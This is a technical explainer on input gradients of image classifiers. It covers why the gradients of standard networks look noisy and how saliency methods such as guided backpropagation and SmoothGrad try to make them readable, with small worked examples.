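# Extracting interpretable information from the gradients of standard neural networks

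## What an input gradient is and what can be asked of it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Its input gradient is the derivative of one of its outputs with respect to every pixel value, with the network's weights held fixed. The gradient has one number for each number in the image, so it can be displayed as an image too. Researchers have used it since at least 2009 to explain what trained networks do. For a standard network, meaning one trained only to do well on unaltered examples, the gradient looks mostly like noise to people, and researchers have developed many procedures to extract something readable from it. In 2018 a group at MIT reported that networks trained to withstand small deliberate distortions have gradients that people can read almost directly.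 This raised the question of whether the patterns that the older procedures produce come from the network or from the procedures themselves.

### From pixels to scores and back

The network in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) is typical of the earlier work. Its input is a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Several layers with some 60 million weights transform these numbers into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit takes a weighted sum of values from the layer below, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional layer, the units are grouped into channels. The units in a channel share one set of weights,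 the filter, and apply it at different positions in the image. This network's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 units, and one responds to the faces of people and animals, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

The scores that come out at the end are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where fᵢ is the logit of class i and the sum runs over all classes. Training also needs one number for how badly the network did on an example. That number is the loss, usually the cross-entropy −log pᵢ, with i the correct class. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying by the local derivative at each step, until it has the derivative with respect to every weight. Training then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

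Extending the backward pass one step beyond the weights gives derivatives with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes this computation as similar to training, except that the weights are fixed and the image is the variable. One forward and one backward pass give all 154,587 derivatives, whereas perturbing the inputs one at a time would take a forward pass for each.

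### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

S = 2h₁ + 3h₂

At the input (2, 0.5) both sums are 1.5, so both units are on and S = 7.5. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the derivative of the score with respect to an input as a sum over all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The slope of ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. From x₁, the path through h₁ contributes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 and the path through h₂ contributes 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, for a total of 5. From x₂, the paths contribute −2 and 3, for a total of 1. The gradient is therefore (5, 1).

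At the input (0.4, 0.1), the first sum is 0.3 and the second is −0.5, so h₂ is now 0 and S = 0.6. Only the paths through h₁ contribute to the gradient, which is (2, −2). The weights have not changed, so an input gradient depends on both the network and the input at which it is computed.

The 5 means that near (2, 0.5), a small increase in x₁ raises the score by five times as much. For example, increasing x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises S from 7.5 to 7.55. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed gradients of this kind as explanations and tried them on, among other things, a model that predicts which molecules cause mutations. They read each entry in the same way, where the sign shows whether the prediction rises or falls when that feature increases, and the absolute value gives the amount.

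All of this holds only near the input. At (0.4, 0.1) the derivative with respect to x₂ is −2, and raising x₂ lowers S until it reaches 0 at x₂ = 0.4. S stays at 0 until x₂ = 0.6, where h₂ switches on, and then rises to 3 at x₂ = 1.6, five times its starting value. The gradient (2, −2) doesn't reflect this rise because h₂ is off at (0.4, 0.1), and a unit that is off passes no derivative back.

On the flat stretch in between, for instance at (0.4, 0.5), the gradient is (0, 0), though both inputs matter a good deal a short distance away. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, illustrates the same failure with a single inactive ReLU. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, gives a perhaps more troubling example. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat.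 At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. So a zero gradient is poor evidence that a pixel is irrelevant. Baehrens and colleagues encountered the problem at the peak of a probability, where the slope is zero in every direction, and suggested using second derivatives. This works at a peak but not on a plateau, where the second derivatives are also zero.

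The gradient also does not give an input's share of the score. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The final capital is more sensitive to the second investment, but the first contributes more of it. In a linear model, multiplying each gradient entry by its input recovers the contributions. In the small network at (2, 0.5), the same multiplication gives 10 + 0.5 = 10.5, while the score is 7.5. The difference of 3 comes from the bias in h₂, which belongs to neither input.

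### The gradient of a logit and the gradient of the loss

Papers on input gradients do not all differentiate the same thing. Some take the logit of a class and others take the loss, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the formula that links them. Written in terms of logits, the cross-entropy loss for class i is ℓᵢ = −fᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Differentiating with respect to the input gives

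∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

The loss gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, minus the logit gradient of the correct class. With two classes it reduces to −(1 − pᵢ)(∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ).

For example, let S be the logit of the correct class, and let its only rival have a constant logit of 0.3. At (0.4, 0.1) the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.57, and the loss gradient is (−0.85, 0.85). At (2, 0.5) the probability is 0.9993 and the loss gradient shrinks to about (−0.0037, −0.0007), although the logit gradient is (5, 1). The loss gradient is therefore close to zero on images that a network classifies with confidence, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a little noise left over from training can outweigh it. Rescaling the picture makes the gradient visible again but also amplifies the noise. With a thousand classes, the loss gradient can also differ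 in pattern from the logit gradient, because the gradients of the rival logits contribute to it.

Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the softmax probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. For example, adding 10x₂ to both logits turns the gradient (5, 1) into (5, 11), yet the network classifies every input exactly as before. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". Their argument proves that logit gradients can be misleading, but not that ordinary training makes them so, and they go on to ask why these gradients are so well behaved in practice. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits avoids the problem, since the added function cancels. The loss gradient can be manipulated in a different way, by adding a ripple of height 0.001 to the loss. This barely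 changes the loss's value but can change its slope by 10 if the ripple's frequency is high enough.

Most attribution work uses the logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), takes it as the quantity to explain whenever there are several classes. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit over the softmax probability when synthesising images because a class's probability can be increased just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

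### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The loss gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it can also be used to cause mistakes. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. At (0.4, 0.1), the small network scores the correct class 0.6 and its rival 0.3. Moving each coordinate by 0.1 in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient changes the input to (0.3, 0.2). The correct class's score drops to 0.2 and the rival wins. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent repeats the step several times and brings the input back within the permitted distance whenever it moves outside it.

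Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for an image and y for its correct label, E for the average over the data, L for the loss, and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than some small ε. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to make the average of that loss as low as possible. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images with projected gradient descent and updating the weights on the attacked images. The resulting network is robust, but only to a degree. The best network that Mądry and colleagues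 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, still got more than half the images wrong under their strongest attack.

### Two questions, one derivative

People use input gradients to answer two quite different questions. The first is which parts of a given image matter for a given output, and answering it is called attribution. Attribution computes the gradient at a real photograph and displays it, often as a saliency map, which marks each pixel by the strength of its effect. The output does not have to be a class score. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, differentiate the activations of a middle layer in a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, and find the frequency bands that most affect that layer.

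The other question is what kind of input a unit responds to, regardless of the image at hand. Synthesis answers it by starting from a blank or random image, computing the gradient of the unit's activation, changing the image slightly along that gradient, and repeating. In the small network, the gradient of h₂ is (1, 1) when the unit is on, so each step raises both inputs, and they grow without limit unless something restrains them. Subtracting a penalty of 0.25(x₁² + x₂²) from the activation makes them settle at (2, 2). The same procedure applied to h₁ settles at (2, −2). So h₂ responds to both inputs being high together and h₁ to a contrast between them, which is a fair description of what the two formulas compute. But the penalty determined the size of these values, and in a real image network it may determine much more. The procedure also fails for h₂ if it starts at (0.4, 0.1), because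 the gradient there is zero.

In one paper, Simonyan and colleagues computed saliency maps for photographs and also generated an image for a whole class, starting from a blank image and using a penalty of the same kind. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert in the online journal Distill, begins by distinguishing these two lines of research, then covers only the second.

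### The claim in dispute

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, the 2018 MIT paper by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, compared the loss gradients of standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues stressed that they had only scaled and clipped the gradients for display. For the photographs, they clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1. They wrote that getting human-aligned information from the gradients of standard networks had "only been possible with additional sophisticated techniques", citing Simonyan and colleagues, Yosinski and colleagues, and *Feature Visualization*.

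The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient at a given image, which is attribution, while two of the three cited works are mainly about synthesis. Tsipras and colleagues also used the gradient of the loss, whereas Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the logit. "Sophisticated" is also open to doubt. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map takes only one backward pass, an absolute value and the maximum over the three colours at each pixel, and *Feature Visualization* calls its own methods "remarkably simple". But it also reports that following the gradient without constraints yields noise, which is Tsipras and colleagues' central point.

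Researchers disagree even about whether the input gradients of standard networks are structured. Tsipras and colleagues found no coherent pattern in them, but two years later Srinivas and Fleuret described them as "highly structured" and set out to explain why. The two groups may disagree partly because they were looking for different things. A gradient can be strongest around the object, and so show roughly where it is, even if a viewer cannot make sense of its fine detail.

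"Human-aligned" describes how a picture looks to people, which is separate from whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly represents what the network computes. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations over ones that may be closer to the network's behaviour. The raw gradient of a standard network is the correct derivative even if it looks noisy, and any procedure that makes it more readable has to change it, average it or add something to it.

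## Why the gradients of standard networks look like noise

A gradient looks like noise when neighbouring pixels have unrelated values, so that it often switches between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. A slow change from dark to light across an image has a low spatial frequency, and an alternation between adjacent pixels has the highest frequency the image can hold. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) compared attribution maps computed from gradients with maps made by covering parts of the image and recording how the score changed. The gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies, and this extra power came from the gradient itself. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can all operate in the same network.

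### Filter statistics

The first layer of an image network typically learns colour blobs and edge filters, each edge filter responding to stripes of a certain width and direction. Photographs contain more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones, so filters for broad stripes respond more strongly than filters for fine ones. Yosinski and colleagues measured the difference in four separately trained networks. Over the ImageNet validation images, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five with the highest averaged 5.4.

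They suggest that the next layer compensates. Suppose one broad filter and one fine filter should affect a second-layer unit equally. A weight of 0.06 on the broad filter contributes 0.06 × 90 = 5.4, so the fine filter needs a weight of 1 to contribute as much. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the fine filter receives almost 17 times as much gradient as the broad one and passes it down to the pixels as fine stripes.

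Yosinski and colleagues measured the activations but only inferred the larger weights. They also assumed that a unit's average activation represents its whole distribution, and they call the idea "only one tentative explanation". A later result makes compensation unlikely to be the main cause of the noise, though it may contribute in trained networks. Muzellec and colleagues found that the gradients of an untrained ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, had about the same frequency profile as those of the trained network. The untrained network's weights are random, so its noise can't come from layers that have learned to compensate.

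### Strided convolution and pooling

Most convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it. One way to do this is a convolution with stride 2, which moves its filter two pixels at a time instead of one. On a row of seven pixels, a filter three pixels wide produces three outputs, which cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 7.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
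| Number of outputs it feeds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If all three weights are 1, the lower row is also the gradient of the summed outputs. A longer row would continue 2, 1, 2, 1, although nothing in the image alternates. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels feed four outputs and others only one. The gradient therefore shows a checkerboard.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, first traced this pattern in images made by generative networks, which often enlarge a small image with the same operation that carries gradients back through a convolution. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the alternating values are w₁ + w₃ and w₂, so training could in principle remove the pattern by making these equal. Odena et al. found that generative networks have difficulty learning such weights in practice, and that stacking several enlarging layers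 often makes the problem worse, producing patterns at several scales.

Making the filter width divisible by the stride removes the uneven overlap, but not necessarily the pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 × 2 filter and stride 2, where three weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. Each pixel feeds one output through one weight, so one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get 1. With stride 1, every pixel away from the border would feed four outputs, one through each weight, and its gradient would be the sum of the weights, 2.

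Max pooling, another common way to shrink the image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. On the backward pass, the pixel with that value receives the whole gradient and the others receive none. If a window holds 0.2 and 0.9 and the incoming gradient is 1, max pooling sends back (0, 1), whereas average pooling would send back (0.5, 0.5). The position of the largest value varies from window to window, so the resulting pattern is less regular than the checkerboard from strides. Odena and colleagues suspected that max pooling caused the disorderly high-frequency patterns they saw alongside the checkerboards.

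The experimental evidence for this cause is fairly good. In one test, Odena and colleagues trained an image generator using gradients from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. When the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the pattern was very mild.

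Muzellec and colleagues lowered the high-frequency power of ResNet50's gradients by replacing max pooling with average pooling, but they also replaced the strided convolutions, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. VGG16 avoids this problem because it shrinks the image only by pooling. In that network, average pooling also lowered the high-frequency power, as did max pooling with stride 1, but raising the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. Some high-frequency power remained in the average-pooling ResNet50, so downsampling explains part of the noise but probably not all of it. *Feature Visualization* likewise calls strides and pooling an important part of the cause, but reports only a partial understanding of why the patterns form.

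### Piecewise linearity and shattered gradients

The small network in the previous section had the gradient (5, 1) at one input and (2, −2) at another. The gradient jumps from one value to the other at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is greater than x₂ and the first unit is on, the gradient is (5, 1) everywhere above the line and (2, −2) everywhere below it. A deep ReLU network also divides its input space into regions of constant gradient. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and the gradient can jump at every boundary.

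Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, measured how quickly these jumps destroy the similarity between gradients at nearby inputs. They built networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is independent of its neighbours.

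Balduzzi and colleagues' explanation uses the sum over paths from the previous section. At random initialisation, the weights along different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only through paths that are active for both. They assume that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Each layer then halves the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share, so after L layers the correlation is 1/2ᴸ. For 10 layers this is about 0.001, and for 24 layers about 0.00000006.

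Skip connections slow this decay. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so some paths bypass the layer's ReLUs. Skip connections alone give a correlation of (3/4)ᴸ, which still decays exponentially. Residual networks such as ResNet50 also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. When a network has both skip connections and batch normalisation, and each layer's contribution is multiplied by a factor β, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1 and 0.1 when β is 1. Without skip connections, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

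They found the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 when they clustered the gradients for 256 images. The clusters were visible in two-layer networks with or without skip connections, but in 50-layer networks only when there were skip connections.

This is strong evidence that gradients shatter, but only indirect evidence about why saliency maps look noisy. The analysis covers only networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They also compare gradients at different inputs, whereas a saliency map looks noisy because of differences between neighbouring pixels at one input. A gradient could be smooth across the image and still change completely from one image to the next. Shattering does imply that much of a map's fine detail may be specific to that exact input, which is the rationale for averaging gradients over slightly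 altered copies of the input.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, studied the noise within a single map in trained networks. They replaced ReLU with the function (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)), which has a smooth bend in place of ReLU's corner. Here β sets the sharpness of the bend, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in this function and computed the average spatial frequency of their gradients. On all three datasets, the average frequency rose as the bend sharpened. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 on their scale for ReLU and 0.202 for a smooth version with β = 0.9. So ReLU's corner contributes to the visible noise, at least in plain convolutional networks.

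Other results from the same experiments fit less well with Balduzzi and colleagues' account. Depth made little difference to the high frequencies, skip connections changed them only slightly, and batch normalisation increased them considerably. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the conflict over skip connections to future work. The findings may not actually conflict, since the two groups measured different kinds of irregularity.

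### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no max pooling. They cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector using the same weights, and repeatedly mix the vectors through attention, which sets how much each patch takes from the others based on their content. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the gradient's average frequency in two networks trained on ImageNet. Over 1,000 images, it averaged 0.263 for ResNet50 and 0.222 for a transformer with 16-pixel patches, about 16% lower.

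The ReLU corner does not seem to explain the remaining noise. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one transformer with each function on Imagenette, the ReLU version had a slightly lower average frequency (0.239 against 0.248). Their theory had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that its mathematical assumptions may not hold for transformers.

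Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from the gradient improved attribution maps less for a transformer than for convolutional networks, and attributed this to the absence of pooling and strides. But splitting an image into patches does involve a stride, since applying the same weights to each 16-pixel patch is a convolution with a 16-pixel filter and stride 16. As in the 2 × 2 example, each pixel is multiplied only by the weights for its position in the patch, so the gradient can have a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) report grid-like artefacts in transformer gradients and trace them to the patches and to attention.

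They also identify a source of instability that does not depend on the grid. Leaving out the bias, they write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X, where L(X) is a linear operation that depends on the input, as attention weights do. By the product rule, the derivative is L(X), the operation the layer applies to this input, plus a term that comes from the change in L as the input changes. The second term can be much larger.

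The one-dimensional function F(x) = (1 + 0.01 sin 1000x)x stays within 1% of x because the multiplier in parentheses stays between 0.99 and 1.01. Its derivative, however, includes the term 10x cos 1000x, which comes from differentiating the multiplier and swings between −10 and 10 near x = 1. For ReLU, the multiplier is either 0 or 1, so the corresponding term is zero except at the corner, and any shattering appears in L(X) instead. Wróbel and colleagues discard the term that comes from differentiating the multiplier because they want to explain the operation applied to the image, not how sensitive that operation is to tiny changes. Their sample maps look cleaner without this term, but it is part of the derivative.

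### Artefact or correct report

A noisy gradient is still the correct derivative, so the disagreement is over what the noise means. The noise may be an artefact of the architecture that appears whatever the network has learned and has little bearing on how the network classifies images. Or it may appear because the function the network computes does depend on patterns that people do not see.

Muzellec and colleagues argue that it is an artefact. Besides the untrained ResNet50, their evidence is a test of how well the gradient predicts small changes in the output, using the approximation f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x). As they removed more of the gradient's high frequencies, the predictions stayed almost as accurate, and were better than those from a shuffled gradient, random noise or zeros. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative. However, a high frequency in the gradient affects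 the prediction only if the change ε also contains that frequency. For instance, making the whole image slightly brighter would not test sensitivity to fine patterns. The result therefore depends on the changes used, and a harder test would apply changes made only of high frequencies.

Mehrpanah and colleagues defend the other view, that noise in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information. They use "frequency" to mean both how finely the gradient varies across the image and how sharply the network's output varies as pixel values change. They derive a link between the two for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, though the derivation rests on an idealised model of networks. In the experiments with smoothed ReLUs, they stopped training at a fixed accuracy to keep the comparison fair. When they let training continue,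 the smoother networks were less accurate, as one would expect if the sharp variation had been useful. But standard methods for setting initial weights suit ReLU better, which could also explain the gap.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) covered the same corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with one fixed patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the trained network's gradient was not zero there. They conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, and that noise arises because networks let irrelevant features through their ReLUs instead of filtering them out. But since the patch never varied, training did not push the network to become insensitive to it. Changing the patch might therefore change the score, in which case the gradient correctly measures a sensitivity that is useless for the task.

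Comparing the gradients of trained and untrained networks can help separate the two explanations, but the comparison must include the patterns themselves, because two images can have the same frequency profile and entirely different patterns. If the gradient for a given photograph kept the same fine pattern after the weights were randomised, learning could not have produced that pattern. The reverse experiment keeps the architecture and changes the training. If the gradient then becomes readable, strides, pooling and ReLUs are not enough on their own to make it noisy. The robust networks of Tsipras and colleagues are evidence of this kind, since their gradients follow edges.

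A more direct test is to isolate the noisy part of the gradient, add a small multiple of it to the image, and see whether the score changes as the gradient predicts. If the noise is a ripple like the one in the function above, the prediction fails after a tiny step. If the score keeps rising, the network depends on the pattern, even if it looks meaningless. Adversarial attacks succeed on standard networks, which suggests that these networks depend on some of the noise. The attacks don't show how much, because they normally use the whole gradient, including its low frequencies and any checkerboard.

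The checkerboard may belong to both categories. The architecture causes it, but a network with strides really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours. Odena and colleagues thought this might make adversarial examples worse, though they had not investigated it. A successful step along the noise would not show that the pattern helps the network classify new images. Showing that would require testing whether such patterns predict the correct class in images the network has never seen.

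## Making a saliency map and reducing its noise

Most methods for making input gradients readable build on the saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues described in 2013. Their procedure leaves most of the noise in place. Later methods reduce it by changing the backward pass, averaging many gradients, stopping the backward pass early or blurring the gradient.

### The 2013 procedure

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is S(I) = w · I + b. Here I is the image written out as a list of pixel values, and the size of each weight in w shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but its score is approximately linear near any particular image I₀. The first-order Taylor expansion is

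S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀)

where w is now the derivative of S with respect to the image, taken at I₀. This has the same form as the linear classifier, with b = S(I₀) − w · I₀. For the small network from the first section, at (2, 0.5), w is (5, 1) and b is 7.5 − 10.5 = −3. The approximation 5x₁ + x₂ − 3 is exact for as long as both hidden units stay on.

The steps for a colour photograph are:

1. Run the photograph through the network and take the logit of one class, usually the top prediction.
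2. Make one backward pass from that logit to the pixels.
3. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
4. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three colour values. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets 0.9.
5. Do the same for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, and average the ten maps.

The resulting map is very close to the raw gradient. Steps 3 and 4 only discard information. Step 5 smooths the map a little, but it would smooth more if it averaged the signed derivatives instead of their absolute values. For example, derivatives of 3 and −3 at the same pixel in two crops average to 3 in this method, but would average to 0 with their signs kept. Tsipras and colleagues' phrase "sophisticated techniques" therefore doesn't describe the saliency map well.

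Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, object to how the map is interpreted rather than to its noise, because the decision's sensitivity to a pixel is not the same as that pixel's contribution to it. The Taylor expansion doesn't make the map a measure of contribution, since the map uses only w and leaves out the pixel values and b.

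Display choices can also change how a map looks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) found that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so a map scaled to its maximum may look almost entirely black. To avoid this, they cap values at the 99th percentile. They also found that absolute values give clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, where a dark object on a bright background and a bright one on a dark background may both be balls but give derivatives of opposite sign. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is worth keeping because it is informative.

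### Finding objects with a noisy map

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects despite the noise. They entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition, in which a program names five classes for each image and draws a box for each class. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. They had trained their network on class labels alone, without any boxes.

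For each predicted class, Simonyan and colleagues took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background. They fitted a colour model to each sample, then used the two models in GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, to divide the image into object and background. They drew the box around the largest connected piece of object. The top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had trained on boxes. Their own 2012 entry, which had also trained on boxes but used older hand-designed image features, had an error of 50.0%.

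This is decent evidence that a standard network's largest gradients tend to fall on the object, but weaker evidence about the rest of the map. GraphCut needs only a rough sample of the object's colours, so scattered errors have little effect, and it fills in whatever the map missed. The comparison with 2012 is also hard to interpret, because part of the gain may come from the deep network classifying images better than the older features did.

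*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) later replicated the method but localised objects less accurately. It applied the same kind of map and a similar segmentation step to VGG-16, which had a top-5 classification error of only 10.9%, and the localisation error on the validation images was 51.5%. A better classifier should have improved localisation, so the result probably depends a good deal on the details of the segmentation and averaging.

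### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, produced similar images with a different method. To see what activated a unit, they ran an image through the network, set every other activation in that unit's layer to zero, and sent the remaining one back to the pixels through a "deconvnet". At each layer, the deconvnet undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU, and then applies the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so the forward pass records the position of each maximum, and the deconvnet puts the value back there.

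Simonyan and colleagues showed that almost all of this is ordinary backpropagation. A gradient also passes back through a convolutional layer by convolution with the flipped filter, and through max pooling by way of the recorded positions. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the unit was off on the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. For a layer of four units, the rules work as follows.

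| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Signal from above, backward pass | −2 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Passed down by backpropagation | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Passed down by the deconvnet | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Passed down by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation has no settings and takes one backward pass. Its pictures are much sharper than the gradient's, with clean outlines of eyes, fur and wheels. Part of the gradient's noise comes from positive and negative paths that nearly cancel. Guided backpropagation keeps only the paths along which the signal stays positive at every ReLU.

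But the negative paths are part of what the network computes. Suppose the small network's score were 2h₁ − 3h₂ instead of 2h₁ + 3h₂. At (2, 0.5) both units are on, and the gradient is (2 − 3, −2 − 3) = (−1, −5). Guided backpropagation blocks the −3 arriving at h₂ and returns (2, −2), so it gives x₁ a positive value although increasing x₁ lowers the score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor the deconvnet computes the true gradient, and they call the result an "imputed" version of it.

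Samek and colleagues point out a further weakness of the deconvnet. Apart from the activation it starts with, it depends on the image only through the recorded pooling positions, so in a network without pooling it produces the same pattern for every image. Springenberg and colleagues had built such a network and found that the deconvnet failed on the network's higher layers, whereas guided backpropagation still gave recognisable structure.

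Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether these pictures distinguish between classes. They chose photographs containing objects of two categories, made a picture for one category, and asked 43 online workers which category it showed. Workers answered correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with deconvolution; guessing would give about 50%. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for both classes. This suggests that much of the sharp detail comes from the photograph's edges and has little to do with the class, which would also explain why the method fails a test in the next section.

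These methods can still help form hypotheses about units in the lower layers. Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet on an earlier ImageNet network and saw aliasing patterns in the second layer, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. When they reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 to 7 pixels, the patterns disappeared and classification improved. Measuring classification performance let them check their hypothesis without relying on the visualizations.

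### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the noise came from the gradient changing sharply between almost identical images. They followed the derivative for a single pixel as they moved a photograph a very short distance in a random direction in the space of images. The images at the two ends of the path looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along it correctly, but the derivative fluctuated strongly. Balduzzi and colleagues' account of shattered gradients would predict this behaviour.

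Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, and average over many noisy copies:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The sum runs over the n copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and about 50 copies, beyond which they saw little change. Using 50 copies takes 50 backward passes instead of one. They judged the results by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background.

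The average gradient over noisy copies of the input is also the exact gradient of the average score over those copies, so SmoothGrad gives the correct derivative of a blurred version of the network. In the small network at (0.4, 0.5), both hidden units are off and the gradient is (0, 0). With noise of standard deviation 0.3, each unit is on in about 41% of the copies, and SmoothGrad approaches (2.0, 0.4) as the number of copies grows. This may well be more useful than zero, but it describes the network's behaviour around the point rather than at it.

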